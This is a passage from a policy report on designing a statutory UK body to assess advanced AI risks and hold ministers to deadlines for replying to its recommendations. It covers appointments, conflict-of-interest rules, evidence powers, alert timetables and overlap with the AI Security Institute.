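Few of the proposals take the CCC, the OBR or the CBO as their model. One exception is *Government in the Age of Superintelligence* (de Minckwitz, 2025), a report for the think tank Policy Exchange. According to City AM's *Government urged to add AI minister to every department*, it recommends an Office for Superintelligence that would operate like the OBR, giving expert guidance to public bodies and auditing how well the government has prepared for new technology. Kanishka Narayan, now the minister for AI, endorsed the report.

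The OBR is an odd model for a body that audits preparedness, because it does not advise public bodies on what to do and is not allowed to consider alternative policies. The CCC is a closer match. Politicians may like the comparison with the OBR because chancellors take its forecasts seriously, but chancellors do so because of the fiscal rules, and AI has no equivalent rules.

In 2023 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, called for an international AI panel modelled on the UN's climate panel. Global Relay's *Global debate on AI regulation gathers pace with call for international panel* reports that they wanted computer scientists rather than political appointees to run it, and that it would gather existing research instead of doing its own. The International AI Safety Report and the UN's scientific panel on AI now do much of what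 they proposed, but neither can require a government to reply.

The clauses below combine parts of existing laws to illustrate what such a right would involve. None of these groups has proposed them as a package.

### What the assessor would do, and for whom

An assessor that only measured models would give ministers little to respond to, as the response to AISI's Mythos tests showed. The act should also require it to judge how well the government is prepared and to recommend action. Making recommendations will draw it into political arguments that the OBR avoids. The act could limit this by letting ministers decide what level of risk is acceptable. The assessor would then report how far their preparations fall short of their own aim. If ministers refuse to state an aim, it could report that.

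The body's remit could also include what the country needs to benefit from AI. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* argues that a small office tracking the growth of computing power could have foreseen the industry's electricity shortage years earlier. The institute wants such forecasting partly so that the government can remove rules before they get in the way. A body that sometimes recommended faster construction would be harder to dismiss as a lobby for regulation, though the extra work might distract it from rare and serious dangers.

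Parliament would also have to decide which AI systems count as "advanced". A fixed threshold for computing power is easy to check, but companies keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount. The Tony Blair Institute recommends leaving such thresholds out of the act and letting expert bodies set them. The assessor could publish a list of advanced systems each year, with reasons, and Parliament could reject additions to stop it from gradually extending its remit to all software.

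Whom an AI assessment body serves affects its cost as well as its independence. Congress sets the Congressional Budget Office's priorities, and according to the UK Parliament transcript, Elmendorf suggested to MPs that this separation from the executive might be one reason the office is so much larger than the OBR. An AI body that worked only for MPs might likewise need its own laboratory.

The Institute for Government explains that the OBR answers to both Parliament and the chancellor. An AI assessor could do the same at much lower cost. It would use the government's test results but would itself lay its reports before Parliament. Ministers could see a draft for a week to correct facts and identify secrets. They would also use that week to argue about the wording, so the act should require the assessor to publish any substantive changes they request, except for the secrets.

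### Members and money

The OBR's rule that MPs can veto the appointment and dismissal of its leaders is a good starting point. To prevent long vacancies, the minister should have to nominate a candidate at least four months before a term ends, or within three months of a resignation. If the minister missed the deadline, the Commons committee could choose from an independent panel's shortlist. This might produce a chair whom ministers distrust and avoid, but they could prevent it by nominating someone on time. The act should also require ministers to keep replying while posts are empty, since vacancies on the American nuclear safety board suspended the energy secretary's duty to reply.

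Members should not hold government jobs connected with the work they assess. The Cabinet Office announced one such job for AISI's vice-chair, as adviser to the AI Taskforce.

Ties to AI companies are harder to handle because many of the best-qualified people have worked for one. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) would exclude from the main committee anyone who works for a company or a government, or earns significant consulting fees from one, but would allow former employees. Up to three people with industry ties could sit on each specialist group of 15 to 20, and companies would have a separate advisory council.

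A British law could use much the same rules, but it would also have to cover shares, since a former employee of an AI developer may still own some. It could require members to sell any shares in AI developers before they start and bar them from joining a developer for a year after they leave. Some good candidates would refuse these terms, especially if their shares were worth millions and not yet easy to sell. The assessment body could still consult them as witnesses without giving them a vote.

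An act cannot stop a later Parliament from cutting the body's budget, but it could require ministers to publish a five-year budget and give Parliament their reasons before reducing it. A body the size of the CCC would cost about £40 million over five years, and its budget should rise with inflation. The Tony Blair Institute suggests that industry could contribute to the cost of safety testing. The government could collect a levy at a rate set in law, so that a company could not threaten to withhold payment after a bad report.

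### Evidence from companies

The assessor would need a right to ask companies for test results, incident reports and access to models. Lord Young of Acton, a Conservative peer, argued in the June debate that Anthropic's decision to let AISI test Mythos showed that developers already have a commercial reason to prioritise safety. Lord Watson, a Labour peer, had warned earlier in the debate that a company more interested in profit might not hold back such a dangerous model. Lord Young also worried that regulation favours large companies over new ones. The act could partly address this by applying only to developers of models on the assessor's list.

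If a company refused to hand over information, the assessor could ask a court to order it to comply. A judge would then decide on any penalty, so the assessor would not have to become a regulator. Some companies might respond to the law by handing over only what it requires and no longer sharing the early results they now give AISI voluntarily. The law would also be of limited use against a developer with no business in Britain.

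Twice a year the assessor should publish a list, like the American nuclear safety board's, of the requests that companies and departments have refused or failed to answer. The list need not describe the evidence requested, and it would let MPs judge whether the assessor could still do its job.

### Reports, alerts and replies

| | Yearly report | Urgent alert |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A date set in the act, with an update after six months | A severe danger that the assessor has confirmed by a second test |
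| First public document | The report, with any secrets in an annex | A short notice within three days |
| Ministers' first answer | Not required | Within 10 days |
| Full reply | Within 60 days | Within 45 days |
| More time | Up to 30 days, if the assessor agrees | None for the first answer, 15 days for the full reply if the assessor agrees |
| Commons debate | Every year, within 28 sitting days of the reply | Within 10 sitting days if ministers reject a recommendation or miss a deadline |

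Sixty days is close to the two months in which departments are supposed to answer select committees. If the time horizon of the leading models doubles every four months, it would grow by about 40% while ministers prepared their reply. Answering faster would be difficult because Whitehall's clearance process leaves policy teams only three or four weeks to work on a reply, even under the CCC's much longer timetable. The act might therefore have to let the AI minister reply after consulting other departments, without needing their consent.

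In each reply, ministers should accept or reject every recommendation. If they accept part of one, they should have to specify the part, name the minister responsible and give a date. They should publish their reasons for every rejection. If the reasons are secret, they should publish as much as they safely can and give the rest to the assessor.

The assessor would then keep a public list showing which recommendations ministers had carried out, accepted but not carried out, rejected or left unanswered. To keep the list readable, the act could limit each yearly report to ten main recommendations. This might force the assessor to leave out something useful, but ministers would find it harder to hide the difficult recommendations among dozens of easy ones.

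The assessor would also have to avoid sending too many alerts. Suppose it reviews 100 worrying test results in a year, of which only five reveal a serious danger. If its test identifies 90% of the serious cases but wrongly flags 10% of the others, it will send about 14 alerts, more than nine of them false. Requiring a second, equally accurate test to confirm each alert would cut the total to five, with about one false alarm, but the assessor would then miss almost one serious danger in five instead of one in ten. The calculation also assumes that the two tests' errors are independent, which would be unlikely if both used the same simulated network.

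### One cyber finding on two timetables

In a hypothetical case, the assessor confirms on Monday 1 March 2027 that a model on sale in Britain can take over a company's network even when people are defending it. It recommends that ministers warn hospitals and power companies, ask the developer to restrict this capability to customers it has vetted, and seek a legal power to order such restrictions if a developer refuses.

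| Day | Date | CCC timetable | Alert procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 March | The assessor can publish, but ministers owe no reply | The assessor tells ministers, the National Cyber Security Centre and the developer |
| 3 | 4 March | Nothing due | It publishes the subject, the severity and the date for a reply |
| 10 | 11 March | Nothing due | Ministers accept or reject each recommendation and list what they have done |
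| 45 | 15 April | Nothing due | Ministers publish their reasons and a dated plan |
| 75 | 15 May | Nothing due | The assessor publishes its opinion of the plan |
| 121 | 30 June | The finding appears in the yearly report | The yearly report checks progress |
| 228 | 15 October | The reply is due | Nothing further due |

If the horizon of the leading models doubles every four months, it would grow by about 6% by the first answer and 29% by the full reply. On the CCC's timetable, it would double before the yearly report came out and be about 3.7 times as long by October.

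The emergency work should not depend on either timetable. The Straits Times reports that governments and companies around the world shut down websites on 22 October 2026 after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. A written answer ten days later would have come too late to protect anyone that day. The cyber security centre needs to start work as soon as it receives the assessor's message. Ministers would probably issue a warning quickly under any law, as they did after the Mythos tests.

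The alert procedure would matter most for the third recommendation because it concerns new duties on developers, which ministers left unexplained after the Mythos tests. This time they would have to accept or reject the new power by 11 March. If they rejected it, they would have to publish their reasons by 15 April and defend the decision in the Commons. They might have good reasons, such as the difficulty of enforcing a British order against an American company. MPs could debate those reasons while the model was still in use.

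### Formulaic answers

A minister can meet all these deadlines without saying much. The reply "We accept the recommendation and will publish a strategy next year" names an action and a date but may change nothing. Ministers rarely gave the CCC an unqualified yes or no, which suggests that many replies to an AI body would be similar.

Publishing the assessor's opinion of each government reply would help journalists and MPs, who rarely have time to compare a long reply with the original recommendation. But officials may then bargain over the recommendations before publication, and the assessor will be tempted to ask for things ministers already intend to do. The Treasury, or whoever reviews the assessor's performance, should therefore not judge it by the share of its recommendations that are accepted.

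### Capture by industry or by one school of thought

Rules on shares and jobs deal with financial interests, but a committee could meet them all even if every member expected AI to cause disaster, or every member considered that fantasy. In 2023 the computer scientist Wendy Hall told a Lords committee that many of the AI safety risks being examined were "hypothetical" and that regulating facial recognition was more important. Lord Rees, the astronomer, said in June 2026 that he worried less about a takeover by superintelligence than about failures or sabotage spreading through electricity grids and other networks. On the other side, ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* claims the support of more than 100 parliamentarians for binding rules on the most powerful AI.

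Like the Climate Change Act, an AI act could list the subjects that members should cover between them, including machine learning, computer security, biology, economics, emergency planning and civil liberties. Members who disagreed with a finding could publish a signed note giving their reasons. Morse and colleagues want the UN panel's experts to represent every credible position, but someone has to decide which positions are credible, and a report that gives every view equal space may not help a minister who has to act.

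They would also let governments add dissenting footnotes to the panel's yearly report and change its text by a two-thirds vote. This might persuade governments to take the report seriously, but a British assessor should not accept it. Ministers can already disagree in their reply, and should not also be able to rewrite the criticism.

Merlo and Leung (2025), in *Is the Office for Budget Responsibility anti-democratic?*, argue that politicians' use of the OBR may narrow their sense of what is possible and shift power towards unelected experts. An AI assessor would have less of this effect in an ordinary year, because no fiscal rule would require a tax rise in response to its forecast. An alert about an imminent attack could put much more pressure on ministers. This is another reason to require a second test, and to let ministers reject the advice if they explain why.

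### Duplicating AISI

Lord Tarassenko's plan would avoid duplication by making AISI the statutory body. That would protect it from sudden closure. But AISI now helps the government prepare for AI, so it would have to judge the results of its own advice. It might also lose some of the access to the prime minister that helped its November letter get a quick response.

A small separate assessor would leave AISI free to do confidential work for ministers. AISI would test the models, and the assessor would examine what the results meant for the country and whether ministers had acted on them. The act should require AISI to share its results with the assessor so that companies do not have to answer the same request twice. However, ministers could deprive the assessor of evidence by telling AISI to study something else. The assessor would therefore need enough money to commission a few tests of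 its own, even if they duplicated some of AISI's work.

If the government also created a regulator, the assessor would still be needed under the division proposed by the Commons committee, because somebody would have to check whether ministers had set sensible limits and given the regulator enough power. But there might not be enough experts to staff three bodies. If there were enough for only two, Parliament could give AISI a protected unit with its own chair, budget and right to publish, although a unit that shares staff and offices with the people it assesses will find it hard to criticise them.

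### Starting before the law is ready

Lord Harper, a Conservative former minister, warned in the June debate against repeating the experience of the Online Safety Act and still discussing an AI law in seven years. Baroness Harding wanted a commission like the Warnock committee, which examined human embryology. The committee produced widely respected principles in its 1984 report, but Parliament did not pass the resulting act until 1990.

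An AI assessor can start work before its act is passed. George Osborne launched the OBR on 17 May 2010, and it published its first forecast four weeks later. The act that gave it legal independence became law on 22 March 2011, about ten months after the launch. The government could appoint an interim AI assessor just as quickly, publish the rules on alerts and replies, and promise to follow them. Before Parliament wrote the ten-day deadline into law, a few months of practice would also show whether it was realistic.

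The interim OBR worked from the Treasury's building, and opponents accused it of bringing forward the release of some job figures to help David Cameron at prime minister's questions. An interim AI assessor would face the same suspicion of favouring the government, and more would be at stake if it decided not to send an alert.

The temporary arrangement also risks becoming permanent. The OBR got its act because Osborne wanted one and put a bill before Parliament within months. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation never got one, and AISI does not yet have one. A government that intended to legislate could publish the bill on the day it appointed the interim assessor, and set an end date for the temporary appointments so that ministers would have to return to Parliament before those appointments expired.
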